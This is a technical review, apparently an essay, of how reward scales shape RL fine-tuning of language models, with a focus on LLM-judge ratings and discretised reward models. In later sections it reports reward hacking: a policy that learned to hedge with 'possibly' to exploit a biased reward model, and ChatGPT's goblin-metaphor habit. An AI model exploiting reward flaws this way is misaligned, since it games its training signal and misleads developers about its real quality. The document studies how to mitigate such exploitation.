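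If the judge can't tell 4s from 5s and rates them all 4, that becomes the top rating. With β = 1, the merged level grows from 65% to 86% of answers, but the odds of former 4s to former 5s within it stay at 9 to 4. The former 4s therefore rise to 60% of all answers, whereas on the full scale they fell to 41%, and the former 5s reach only 27% instead of 50%. Lowering β barely helps because it raises both kinds of answer by the same factor, so the former 5s can never exceed 0.20/0.65, or 31%.

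Suppose instead that the judge keeps its five distinctions but reports them as 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on a scale from 1 to 10. Every gap doubles, which has the same effect as halving β, so the top level now reaches 75% at β = 1, as it did before at β = 0.5. If the ratings ran from 1 to 10 in steps of 2.25, the top level would reach 80%. Neither change gives the policy new information about the answers, and multiplying β by the same factor as the gaps undoes the effect. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit by giving the reward scale its own setting, η, alongside β, and only the ratio of the two matters at the optimum.

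A compressed scale has the opposite effect. If a judge's ratings rose by only half a point per level, β = 1 would produce the distribution in the β = 2 row, with 34% of answers at the top level.

### Saturation at the top level

In the example, no answer can become more than five times as likely, because the top level started at 20% and can't exceed 100%. With the merged scale, the limit is 1.5 times. Dymetman states this as an upper limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy, equal to minus the logarithm of the top level's starting probability (1.61 for the five-level scale and 0.43 for the merged one). A policy that already earns the top rating on 90% of its answers can change very little, however much those answers differ in quality.

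The mean rating starts to rise more slowly well before it reaches the top of the scale. As 1/β increases, the mean rises at a rate equal to the variance of the policy's ratings, and this variance shrinks as more of the answers have top ratings. In the example, the variance falls from 0.88 for the reference policy to 0.48 at β = 1 and 0.23 at β = 0.5.

The same slowdown appears when developers train in rounds, using each round's policy as the reference for the next. Matrenok and colleagues show that N rounds with the same β reach the same optimum as a single round with β/N. Four rounds at β = 1 would raise the share of 5s from 20% to 50%, then to 75%, 90% and 96%. The mean rating would rise by 0.66 points in the first round, then by 0.34, 0.16 and 0.07.

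Most groups also end up completely tied in GRPO, where a group of answers with equal ratings provides no training signal. If groups of eight independent answers were sampled from the policy after each of these rounds, all eight would tie in 0.4% of groups after the first round, 10% after the second and 72% after the fourth. On the merged scale, 31% of groups would already tie after the first round.

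Prompts saturate at different speeds because the effect of β depends on how often the reference policy already reaches the top level. For a two-level scale, Dymetman calculates that bringing 90% of answers to the top level takes a β of 0.23 if the reference policy starts at 10% and 0.45 if it starts at 50%. Using one β for every prompt therefore sets different target success rates for different prompts.

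### Where real training departs from the optimum

The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any set of probabilities. Dymetman gives an example where it can't, with three-token answers from a vocabulary of three. The judge accepts an answer if its first and last tokens match, but the policy has to choose the last token without seeing the first. At β = 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on the three accepted answers that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. The exact optimum puts about half of the probability on the six accepted answers whose middle token differs from the other two.

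Language models can see all the earlier tokens, so this handicap is much harsher than theirs. But at small β, even a policy that could represent the optimum collapsed, because early training steps drove it towards a single accepted answer. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so the final policy can depend as much on the path training takes as on the optimum.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write a random number that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. The optimal policy would keep the base model's odds between the two numbers. Instead, all but one of the standard runs settled on a single number, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. When the rewards included a bonus for the less likely number, many runs produced both about equally often, so the model was capable of giving both.

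Sampling is one likely cause of the collapse. A policy that writes one top-rated answer three times as often as another also reinforces it three times as often, so the common answer becomes even more common. The KL penalty pulls the odds back toward the reference model's, but only weakly when β is small. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to maximising average reward and treats the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

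A stronger penalty can preserve variety, but it sometimes severely limits how many problems the model learns to solve. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a small Qwen model trained with β = 0.3 on the PantryPlan task scored 0.93 on an index of diversity among correct answers, close to its starting score of 0.91. With the same penalty on another task, MathIR, the model solved only 21% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 82% for a method that replayed solutions found earlier in training.

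A low KL divergence doesn't prove that the policy kept the old proportions, either. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked the divergence in both directions and found that raising β reduced the penalised divergence much faster than the divergence in the opposite direction. The latter is large when a policy drops answers that the reference policy would give.

Shared parameters are another cause. The formula sets each answer's probability separately, but a language model computes all of them with the same weights, so an update on one answer also changes the probabilities of similar answers. In one experiment by Matrenok and colleagues, the log-ratios of the better answers fell at first, even though their targets were above zero. Matrenok and colleagues attribute this to the larger updates on the worse answers, which also affected the better ones until the model learned to separate the two kinds.

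**Noisy ratings.** A judge may give the same answer a 4 on one reading and a 5 on the next. If training fits the log-ratio with a squared error, it settles on the average of the targets, which is the target for the mean rating. The KL-penalised objective has the same optimum, because it too depends only on each answer's mean rating. (This assumes that Z(x) is also computed from mean ratings.)

Noise in a judge's ratings can separate answers that share the same most common rating. Suppose one answer gets a 5 on 90% of readings and another gets a 5 on 60%, and both get a 4 otherwise. Their means are 4.9 and 4.6, and with β = 0.5 the odds between them shift by a factor of exp(0.3/0.5), or about 1.8, in favour of the first. But training rarely includes many ratings of the same answer. The policy has to average over similar answers instead, and with few of them it may fit the noise.

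In the mathematical model of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a policy trained on noisy right-or-wrong rewards without a KL penalty ends up always right or always wrong, depending on whether the reward's accuracy is above or below a threshold. With a KL penalty of any positive weight β, the policy instead settles on one stable mixture of right and wrong answers, though the mixture can be almost entirely wrong if β is tiny.

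Every log-ratio starts at zero and must move to its target. If early stopping left them all the same fraction of the way there, the result would be the optimum for a larger β. For example, stopping halfway to the targets for β = 0.5 would give the policy for β = 1, once its probabilities were rescaled to add up to one.

In practice, log-ratios don't all change at the same rate, and with a small β they may never get close to their targets. Matrenok and colleagues used percentile ranks as rewards, and with β = 0.001 only about the top 1% of the reference policy's answers had a target log-ratio above zero. Training then lowers the probability of nearly every answer in the training data and relies on generalisation to move that probability to better answers. Their best results on chat came from an even smaller β of 0.0003. But at such small values of β, the policies improved quickly and later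 deteriorated sharply, so the final policy depended heavily on when training stopped.

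## The case for finer scores

When two answers tie, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's odds between them. People who favour finer scores argue that many of these ties are unnecessary. Just before a judge writes "4", it assigns a probability to every rating on the scale. Those probabilities often favour one of the tied answers, but recording only the integer discards that preference.

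Suppose a judge rates two answers with these probabilities:

| Answer | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely rating | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.7 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.3 |

Answer A's expected rating, its probability-weighted average, is 3 × 0.35 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.05 = 3.7, which is 0.6 below B's. Training on the integer ratings leaves the odds between A and B unchanged. With the expected ratings and β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds in favour of B by exp(0.6/0.5), or about 3.3. In GRPO, if a group contains only A and B, both advantages are zero with the integer ratings, while the expected ratings give −1 for A and +1 for B.

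The KL-penalised optimum depends only on mean ratings, so training a policy on expected ratings has the same target as training it on a very large number of sampled ratings, but without the sampling noise.

Developers can recover the lost preference in three ways. They can read the probabilities of the score tokens, which takes a single call to the judge. They can sample several ratings and average them, which works with any judge but gives only an estimate. In the example, one sampled rating per answer puts B ahead 54% of the time, ties 40% of the time and puts A ahead 6% of the time, while averages of ten ratings put B ahead almost every time. They can also use a probe, a small model that predicts quality from the judge's activations (the numbers its network computes while reading the answer). A probe may capture information that the score tokens don't reflect, but it needs access to the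 judge's internals and usually some labelled answers for training.

### Expected ratings against most likely ratings

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested the first option in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, using pairs of answers with a known human preference. Four judges (GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B) rated each answer separately from 1 to 9, rated both in one prompt, or picked the better one, with and without writing a brief explanation first. The mean of the judge's distribution was more accurate than its most likely value in 92 of 120 cases.

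When the judges rated each answer separately and gave no explanation, using the mean rating instead of the most likely one raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama. Nearly all of the gain comes from breaking ties. The most likely rating tied on 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama's, and each tie counted as half a correct answer. The mean was higher for the right answer in 72% of GPT-4o's tied pairs and 69% of Llama's. That alone would add 3.7 points for GPT-4o and 6.7 for Llama, close to the actual gains of 4.0 and 7.1.

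The most likely rating ties so often because it reflects only the peak of the distribution. Between answers A and B, 30% of the probability moves from 3 to 5, but the peak stays at 4. A longer scale doesn't solve this. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely ratings still tied on 20% of pairs, probably because the peaks fall on round numbers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that 67% of answer pairs tied when GPT-5 rated them on a 0 to 100 scale. GPT-4o's mean ratings on the 1 to 99 scale, rounded to whole numbers, tied on only 3% of pairs. Its unrounded mean was no more accurate there than on the 1 to 9 scale, so a developer who can read the probabilities has little reason to use a longer scale.

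The mean rating doesn't show how sure the judge is. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5 has the same mean as one that is certain of a 3. Wang and colleagues also tried lowering the mean when the judge's probabilities spread widely below it, which raised Llama's accuracy from 79.3% to 79.9%.

Yasunaga and colleagues saw a much larger gain. Replacing integer ratings from 0 to 10 with expected ratings raised their fine-tuned judge's score on RewardBench from 66.9% to 84.6%. Some of this gain may come from how they counted ties. On one subset the integer judge scored 35.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, which could be because ties counted as errors.

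Integer scores may still add information when expected scores are available. *JudgeMoE* (2026), which aggregates judges' outputs, reports a mean rank correlation of 0.26 using integer scores alone, 0.31 using expected scores alone and 0.37 using both.

### What reasoning does to the spread

Developers often ask a judge to reason before it gives a rating. Wang and colleagues found that this makes the judge's distribution over ratings much narrower. On the 1 to 9 scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution averaged about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one. Once a judge has written, for example, that an answer is sound but leaves out a warning, the rating is nearly settled. Much of the uncertainty is then about which explanation the judge will write.

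Asking the judge to explain its rating first removes much of the benefit of the mean. When judges rated responses separately on RewardBench, the mean beat the most likely rating by 7.4 points without an explanation but by only 2.3 points with one, averaged over the four judges. The mean was also more accurate without an explanation in 30 of the 40 cases where the judge gave scores. Similarly, in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the judge, OLMo2-32B, agreed better with people when it gave the score before the explanation. This order also cut the tokens needed per judgment from about 150 to 10.

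These judges wrote ordinary explanations, and Wang and colleagues tried only one such prompt per format, so the results may not carry over to models trained to reason at length. But a reasoning model's ratings of the same answer can also vary widely, which a single rating doesn't show. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had judges rate the same MT-Bench answers three times and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.51, and Llama 3.1 scored 0.27. To estimate the spread, a developer would have to sample several chains of reasoning. Yasunaga and colleagues decided against this because of the computation required, and because their judge did about as well without reasoning.

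### Unstable ratings and latent scores

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge's ratings vary when it rates the same answer repeatedly. Twelve judges rated answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. A rating matched the judge's most common rating for that answer only 70% to 80% of the time for the most stable judges, and 40% to 50% for the least stable.

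Each prompt had two answers, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. On a 1 to 5 scale, the preferred answer got a higher rating in only 17% to 50% of pairs, depending on the judge. Counting ties as agreement raises the range to 75% to 94%.

A 1 to 10 scale raised the strict figures to between 30% and 61%, but some of the broken ties favored the wrong answer. For Llama 3 70B, the share of ties fell from about 43% to 27%, and nearly three-quarters of that drop went to the preferred answer. For InternLM2.5 20B, ties fell from 69% to 34%, and the drop split almost evenly between the preferred answer and the other one.

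Girrbach and colleagues then tested three latent scores, which come from the judge's probabilities or activations instead of its written output. These were the expected rating, the probability of "yes" when asked whether the answer is good, and the output of a probe. Across ten sets of answer pairs, expected ratings were 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate than written 1 to 10 ratings for Phi-4, Llama 3.3 70B and Selene-1 70B, even though ties between written ratings were broken at random.

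On benchmarks that measure correlation with reference ratings, the gain vanished. Selene-1's average correlation was 0.64 using expected ratings and 0.63 using written ones, and Llama's was 0.60 and 0.61. This fits the explanation that expected ratings help mainly by breaking ties, because breaking ties hardly changes the correlation when answers to many different prompts vary widely in quality.

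In the test closest to training, judges scored 22 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Using expected ratings raised their rank correlation with GPT-5-mini's ordering from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama, from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene-1 and from 0.38 to 0.42 for Phi-4. However, the answers came from 22 models, and samples from a single policy are probably harder to rank.

Expected ratings can also fail badly. With Qwen3 14B, they were accurate on 64% of pairs, compared with 74% for written ratings, and their correlation with GPT-5-mini's ordering was −0.15. A probe on the same model's activations reached 78% accuracy and a correlation of 0.46, so the activations held useful information that the score probabilities did not accurately reflect. The "yes" probability also reached 78%, but its values were mostly close to 0 or 1, so it matched graded ratings less well. Prometheus-v2 7B didn't follow the instruction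 to output only a rating, which made its expected ratings useless.

### Does the judge know more than it reports?

Probes seem to give the most direct evidence that a judge has more information about quality than its rating conveys. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 rate 1,600 news summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They trained probes on expert ratings of 1,280 of them and tested the probes on the rest. The probes matched the expert ratings better than the judges' own ratings did in seven of eight cases, although two of the leads were small compared with their uncertainty.

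The gap was widest for fluency, where alpha was −0.42 for Gemma's ratings and 0.56 for the probe. But the probe may have recovered something other than Gemma's judgment. The judging prompt asked for text without formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case. Gemma may have marked them down as instructed, while the probe learned from the experts' ratings that lower case didn't matter. Haldar and colleagues also rounded the judges' expected ratings to whole numbers before the comparison, which discarded information a developer could have used.

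Other evidence suggests that probes help less with ratings than with comparisons. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 judges on a benchmark where the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts were right 45.6% of the time, compared with 84.6% for probes on their activations, or 68.6% after a correction for length and other surface features. When judges rated one answer at a time on two other benchmarks, the probes had no advantage, though each benchmark had only 80 human-graded scores, so a small gain would have been hard to detect. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest that probes help when the error arises between the judge's internal state and its output. That would also account for the probe's success with Qwen3 14B.

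### Training a judge on its expected rating

Developers who can fine-tune the judge can try to improve the probabilities themselves. Ordinary fine-tuning treats ratings as unrelated words, so if the correct rating is 5, writing 4 is as wrong as writing 1. A regression loss takes the distance into account:

loss = (expected rating − correct rating)² − λ · log P(correct rating)

The first term pulls the expected rating towards the target. The second term, weighted by λ, makes the judge more likely to write the correct number.

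Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, add a squared error of this kind to the usual fine-tuning loss for a judge of proof steps. They point out that target scores of 3.6 and 4.4 both become 4 if the judge learns only from whole numbers. Their judge still writes whole numbers, which are easy to read and check, but the reward is the expected rating.

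If the judge reasons before rating, training also has to find the explanations that lead to good ratings. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning. The judge writes several explanations for each answer, and training favours those that lead to a low regression loss. Suppose the correct rating is 5 and two explanations both lead to a written 5, but their expected ratings are 4.99 and 4.70. The first explanation earns a higher reward, whereas a reward based on the written rating would be the same for both.

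A 7-billion-parameter Mistral judge trained this way reached an average correlation of 0.679 with the reference ratings on four benchmarks. Its starting checkpoint, which was trained with a regression loss but no reinforcement learning, reached 0.632. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only exact matches reached 0.641, and a reward based on the squared error of the written rating reached 0.634. Most of the gain therefore came from applying squared error to the expected rating rather than the written one. The judge improved only on the three benchmarks that differed most from the training data.

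Averaging the expected ratings from ten explanations raised the correlation only from 0.679 to 0.681. A judge trained like this may therefore need only one call per answer, even though it writes an explanation before rating.

### Access, cost and the missing link to training

Providers of commercial models don't always reveal all the probabilities. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which returned only the 20 most likely tokens, and assigned a probability of 0.00001 to any missing rating. Such a small probability barely changes the expected rating on a 1 to 5 scale, but on a 0 to 100 scale, 20 tokens can't cover all the ratings. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) ran into the same limit with a commercial judge that answered yes or no.

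Repeated sampling avoids this problem but can take many calls to the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about 3 verdicts, and reaching 95% took 11. On the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 verdicts. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) averaged 64 calls for each solution to a maths problem. At that rate, GRPO with eight answers per prompt would need 512 calls for every prompt.

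Those calls reduce only sampling noise. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) notes that agreement between repeated samples from the same prompt measures only that noise. If a judge overrates long answers, the average of its ratings will settle on an inflated value, and the expected rating will be inflated too.

The largest gap in the argument is that these studies do not directly show that finer scores train better policies. Wang and colleagues did not test whether their more accurate judges would train better policies. Yasunaga and colleagues trained a policy on expected ratings, but their evidence for choosing these over integers was the judge's accuracy on RewardBench. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained small policies on labels from probes. The policies improved greatly on the benchmark of misleading answers and little or not at all on another, but the labels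 were comparisons rather than scores, and the probes had learned from human preferences.

A benchmark also gives credit for every tie broken correctly, but in training the wrong guesses matter too. Breaking Llama's ties by the mean rating still favoured the worse answer about 30% of the time, and critics object that the finest differences are mostly noise. GRPO makes this noise more serious because, in a group of two answers, expected ratings of 4.00 and 4.01 produce the same advantages as 3.7 and 4.3.

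## The case for coarse levels

People who favour coarse levels think many differences between good answers matter as little as the gap between scores of 4.00 and 4.01. They consider a tie the right result for two equally good answers. They argue that a policy trained on a finer score will learn to produce whatever else raises the score, such as a particular tone or phrase.

Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, make this case most fully. They studied reward models, whose scores can be any decimal number, so exact ties almost never occur. Suppose a user asks for the name of a man who has won the singles title at Wimbledon, and a reward model scores five answers (the scores are made up):

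| Answer | Correct | Score | Advantage, raw scores | Advantage, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roger Federer | yes | 21 | +1.08 | +0.82 |
| Novak Djokovic | yes | 18 | +0.82 | +0.82 |
| Andy Murray | yes | 14 | +0.48 | +0.82 |
| Andy Roddick | no | −3 | −0.98 | −1.22 |
| Tim Henman | no | −8 | −1.41 | −1.22 |

Every correct answer outscores every wrong one, but GRPO rewards Federer more than twice as much as Murray, even though the user has no reason to prefer Federer.

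The problem gets worse as the policy improves. Once it stops naming Roddick and Henman, a group might contain only the three champions, with advantages of +1.16, +0.12 and −1.28. Training now pushes Murray, a correct answer, down harder than it pushed Roddick down before. With two levels, the three champions tie, so the group doesn't change the policy.

At the KL-penalised optimum, tied answers keep the same odds relative to each other as before training. This is a loss if one of them is better, but it is what a developer should want if they are equally good. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) relies on this property to reduce false claims. The reward is 1 if retrieved documents support everything in an answer and 0 otherwise, and the KL penalty preserves the base model's probabilities for correct answers.

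### Two ways to be wrong about a pair

A reward model can fail to separate answers that differ in quality, or it can separate answers that don't. Viswanathan and colleagues measure the two failures separately. For a score r, a tolerance ε and two answers a and b to the same prompt:

discriminative ability = P( r(a) − r(b) > ε, given that a is better than b )

specificity = P( |r(a) − r(b)| < ε, given that a and b are equally good )

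Oversensitivity is the complement of specificity. In the Wimbledon example, a tolerance of 6 points gives a discriminative ability of 100%. Specificity is 75%, because one of the four equally good pairs, Federer and Murray, is more than 6 points apart. With a tolerance of 1 point, specificity is zero.

Accuracy over all pairs is an average of the two measures, weighted by the numbers of unequal and equal pairs. A benchmark with only unequal pairs therefore can't detect oversensitivity. This may help explain why, as Viswanathan and colleagues report, some reward models that imitate human preferences almost perfectly work poorly for training other models. Kim, Kang and colleagues, in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, likewise found only a weak correlation between a reward model's benchmark results and the quality of the policies it trains.

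### A perfect ranking can lose to a threshold

The main theorem concerns a prompt whose answers are either good or bad. Scores are scaled so that bad answers average 0 and good answers average 1. Each answer's score is its group's average plus noise drawn uniformly from −1/2 to 1/2. Bad answers therefore score between −1/2 and 1/2, and good answers between 1/2 and 3/2. These ranges meet but don't overlap, so the scores rank every good answer above every bad one.

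Subtracting one answer's noise from another's gives a number between −1 and 1, with values near zero the most likely. For a tolerance between 0 and 1, this leads to

discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = 1 − (1 − ε)²

average of the two = 1/2 + ε − (3/4)ε²

For the raw score, the average of discriminative ability and specificity is highest at a tolerance of ε = 2/3, where the two measures are 7/9 and 8/9 and their average is 5/6. Applying a threshold at 1/2, which turns every score above it into a 1 and every score below it into a 0, gives 1 on both measures.

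How much this proves depends on its assumptions. The limit of 5/6 comes from noise that exactly fills the gap between the groups. If the noise were at most half as wide, some tolerance would give the raw score full marks on both measures, as a tolerance of 10 does in the Wimbledon example. (A defender of coarse levels could answer that GRPO applies no tolerance, so even this comparison flatters the raw score.)

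The threshold also has to be in the right place. If it falls at the centre of a group of equally good answers, it separates half of the pairs in that group. With as many good pairs as bad ones, a threshold that misses the midpoint by about 18% of the gap does no better than the raw score at its best tolerance. If quality has several levels, a single threshold also erases real differences. Viswanathan and colleagues expect their derivation to extend to several levels but haven't shown that it does.

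They do relax the assumption about noise. With normally distributed noise, the ranking is no longer perfect, but the midpoint threshold still has the higher average at every noise level and every tolerance smaller than the gap. This advantage approaches zero as the noise approaches zero.

If the gap is twice the standard deviation of the noise, the raw score ranks a good answer above a bad one 92% of the time and below it 8% of the time. The threshold gets the order right 71% of the time and wrong 2.5% of the time, and the rest are ties. Its specificity is 73%, which averages with the 71% to 0.72, compared with at most 0.68 for the raw score. The raw score orders most of the tied pairs correctly, so whether the threshold is a good trade depends on giving the two measures equal weight, as the theorem does.

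### Grouping scores by the model's own uncertainty

In practice, nobody knows where the threshold should go or how many levels a prompt needs. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore use the reward model's uncertainty to set both, separately for each prompt's answers. Their method requires no retraining.

The algorithm first estimates how uncertain each score is. It runs the reward model on every answer four times with dropout, which randomly switches off 2% of the network's units, and takes the standard deviation of the four scores. It then treats each score as normally distributed and calculates the probability that two answers' scores lie within a distance Δ of each other.

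If every Wimbledon score has a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.8. With Δ = 10, the probability is then 86% for Federer and Murray, who are 7 points apart, and under 1% for Murray and Roddick, who are 17 apart.

Next, the algorithm merges answers into groups, starting with each answer on its own. Every pair of answers in a group must have a probability above a cut-off p*. With a cut-off of 0.8, the three champions form one group and the two losing players another. Finally, the algorithm ranks the groups from lowest to highest average score and replaces each answer's score with its group's rank, so the losing players get a 1 and the champions a 2.

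Checking every pair prevents a long chain of small differences from merging the whole scale into one group. However, if three answers score 0, 6 and 12 with little uncertainty, the middle one can join either neighbour but not both. The grouping then ties it with one and puts it a full level from the other, although both are equally distant.

Viswanathan and colleagues chose Δ and p* for each reward model using only 13 handwritten prompts. They used Δ = 10 and p* = 0.8 for two versions of Skywork, 5 and 0.6 for GRM, and 0.08 and 0.8 for ArmoRM, whose scores span a much narrower range. During GRPO, the extra runs slowed training from 64.3 to 55.8 prompts per minute.

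Varying the number of dropout runs between 3 and 12 barely changed Skywork V1's results. Since three runs give a very rough estimate of a standard deviation, the uncertainty may matter less than the method's rationale suggests. When the estimated uncertainty is small compared with Δ, the algorithm simply groups scores less than Δ apart.

### Fewer false differences, and fewer true ones

Viswanathan and colleagues first tested the grouping on the "Ties" part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Each prompt has one or more correct answers and at least three wrong ones. They assumed that all the correct answers to a prompt were equally good and all the wrong ones equally bad. They counted two scores as equal if they differed by less than 10% of the spread of scores for that prompt.

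| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw → grouped | Specificity, raw → grouped | Average, raw → grouped | Average, median threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 70.8% → 74.9% | 64.0% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 71.7% → 73.2% | 63.7% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 69.2% → 80.6% | 62.9% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 64.4% → 70.7% | 62.2% |

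The raw scores confirm the diagnosis, since all four models nearly always scored a correct answer above a wrong one but also separated more than half of the equally good pairs. Grouping raised the average of the two measures for every model, though only slightly for the Skywork models. In the test of dropout runs, Skywork V1's specificity with the usual four runs was only 43.6%, barely above the 42.4% for its raw scores, so its gain may be less reliable than it appears in the table.

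Grouping looks much worse on the benchmark's own accuracy measure. A prompt passes only if every correct answer outscores every wrong one, so a single tie between a correct and a wrong answer fails it. Grouping lowered Skywork V1's accuracy from 99.0% to 74.5% and GRM's from 83.3% to 35.3%. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that the benchmark tolerates too much oversensitivity. That is fair, but GRM's 48-point drop also means that its groups often mixed correct and wrong answers.

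Splitting each prompt's scores at the median sets the boundary without regard to the answers' quality. As the last column shows, this did worse than leaving the scores unchanged for all four models.

### A policy that learned to say "possibly"

Oversensitivity matters most if a policy can exploit it. To test whether one can, Viswanathan and colleagues trained reward models with a deliberate flaw. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer prompts whose instructions a program could check. In most of the training pairs, the preferred answer followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the remaining 10% or 20%, the two answers were equally correct, and the preferred one hedged more, with words such as "possibly" and "maybe". These reward models favoured correct answers but also rewarded hedging.

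Policies trained on the raw scores got better at following instructions and then got worse. With 20% hedging pairs, their answers became less correct and hedged more and more. One prompt was a riddle about a place that is easy to get into but hard to get out of. By step 112 of training, the raw-score policy's answer used "possibly" throughout. The policy trained on grouped scores answered that it was a casino by step 64, with a little hedging, and its answer didn't change after that. Across three runs, grouping limited the hedging and preserved performance on the main task.

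A simpler remedy, limiting the most extreme 20% of scores, worked well when 10% of the pairs were hedging pairs but failed badly when 20% were. Raw scores hurt performance even at 10%, although the policy's hedging was not obviously excessive.

This experiment favours grouping, because the flaw it tests is a small bonus on equally correct answers, which grouping removes. Still, real reward models do have such flaws. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that they react to length, expressed uncertainty and the style of particular models. Its more targeted fix uses linear probes on the reward model's activations to reduce the simpler biases, including those towards length and uncertainty, without a significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2.

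A policy can pick up a habit from its rewards, as ChatGPT did with goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, starting with GPT-5.1. One cause was that OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about such creatures when training a "Nerdy" personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality wrote 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, and that the habit spread to other modes.

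The goblin metaphors show how far the effects of a reward for style can spread, but grouping scores into coarse levels might not have prevented them. OpenAI describes the rewards for these metaphors as particularly high. If a bonus is large enough to lift an answer into the next group, grouping doesn't remove it and may increase it.

### Reinforcement learning with real reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues then used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the four off-the-shelf reward models, sampling eight answers per prompt. Half of the 60,000 prompts were instruction-following and maths problems, and half were real user requests. The team ran every setup with three random seeds and two values of β, and tested the trained models on IFEval (instruction following), GSM8K (school maths) and MATH (competition maths). The starting model scored 77.5% on IFEval, 77.3% on GSM8K and 47.2%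 on MATH.

The four models, three tests and two values of β make 24 comparisons. Grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them, and Viswanathan and colleagues count the other 14 as no clear difference. The MATH results for three of the reward models show what lies behind such a count:

| Reward model | β | Raw scores | Grouped scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 0.01 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 |
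| Skywork V1 | 0.05 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.01 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.05 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 0.01 | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 |
| GRM | 0.05 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |

Grouping helped most clearly for GRM at β = 0.01, where it limited the damage but still left the policy below its starting maths score of 47.2%. For Skywork V2 at β = 0.05, the grouped average is 18 points lower because one of the three runs collapsed and answered the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question. The collapse also made the standard deviation so large that the drop does not count as a clear difference. Policies trained on raw scores failed in the same way more often.

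In these six rows, a stronger KL penalty helped more than grouping. For each of the three reward models, raw scores with β = 0.05 beat grouped scores with β = 0.01. A developer worried about an exploitable reward could therefore try raising β before grouping the scores, at least on tasks like these. All the results come from a single base model. Viswanathan and colleagues also warn that coarser rewards may slow learning and lower a policy's peak performance.

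### Which differences do harm

The theorem treats the separation of equally good answers as random noise, which may not hurt training. *ReDit* (2025) deliberately adds random noise to discrete rewards. On average, this matched the performance of ordinary GRPO in about a tenth of the training steps and performed 4% better after training of similar length.

The two findings are compatible if the harm comes from differences that follow a pattern. A policy can learn to hedge because hedging raises the score every time, whereas random bonuses average out. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score, so its errors are likely to follow features of the text. An AI judge's sampled ratings also vary when it rates the same answer more than once, and that part of the error is closer to the noise that *ReDit* adds. The case for coarse levels is therefore stronger as a remedy for a judge's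 stable biases than for its inconsistency, and specificity doesn't distinguish the two.

The theoretical analysis in *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes reward exploitation mainly to nearly the opposite fault, a reward that can't reliably tell excellent answers from merely great ones. When the reward model can't separate two top answers with confidence, Viswanathan and colleagues would treat them as tied, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues would improve the reward until it can. Treating them as tied is safer when the remaining differences are matters of taste or style, but when excellent answers really are better, it removes the signal that a strong policy still needs.

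### From reward models to a judge's scale

None of these experiments used a judge that rates answers from 1 to 5. The grouping algorithm starts from continuous scores and draws new boundaries for each prompt, placing them in gaps between the answers' scores where it can. A judge's scale has the same boundaries for every prompt, and one of them may split a group of equally good answers.

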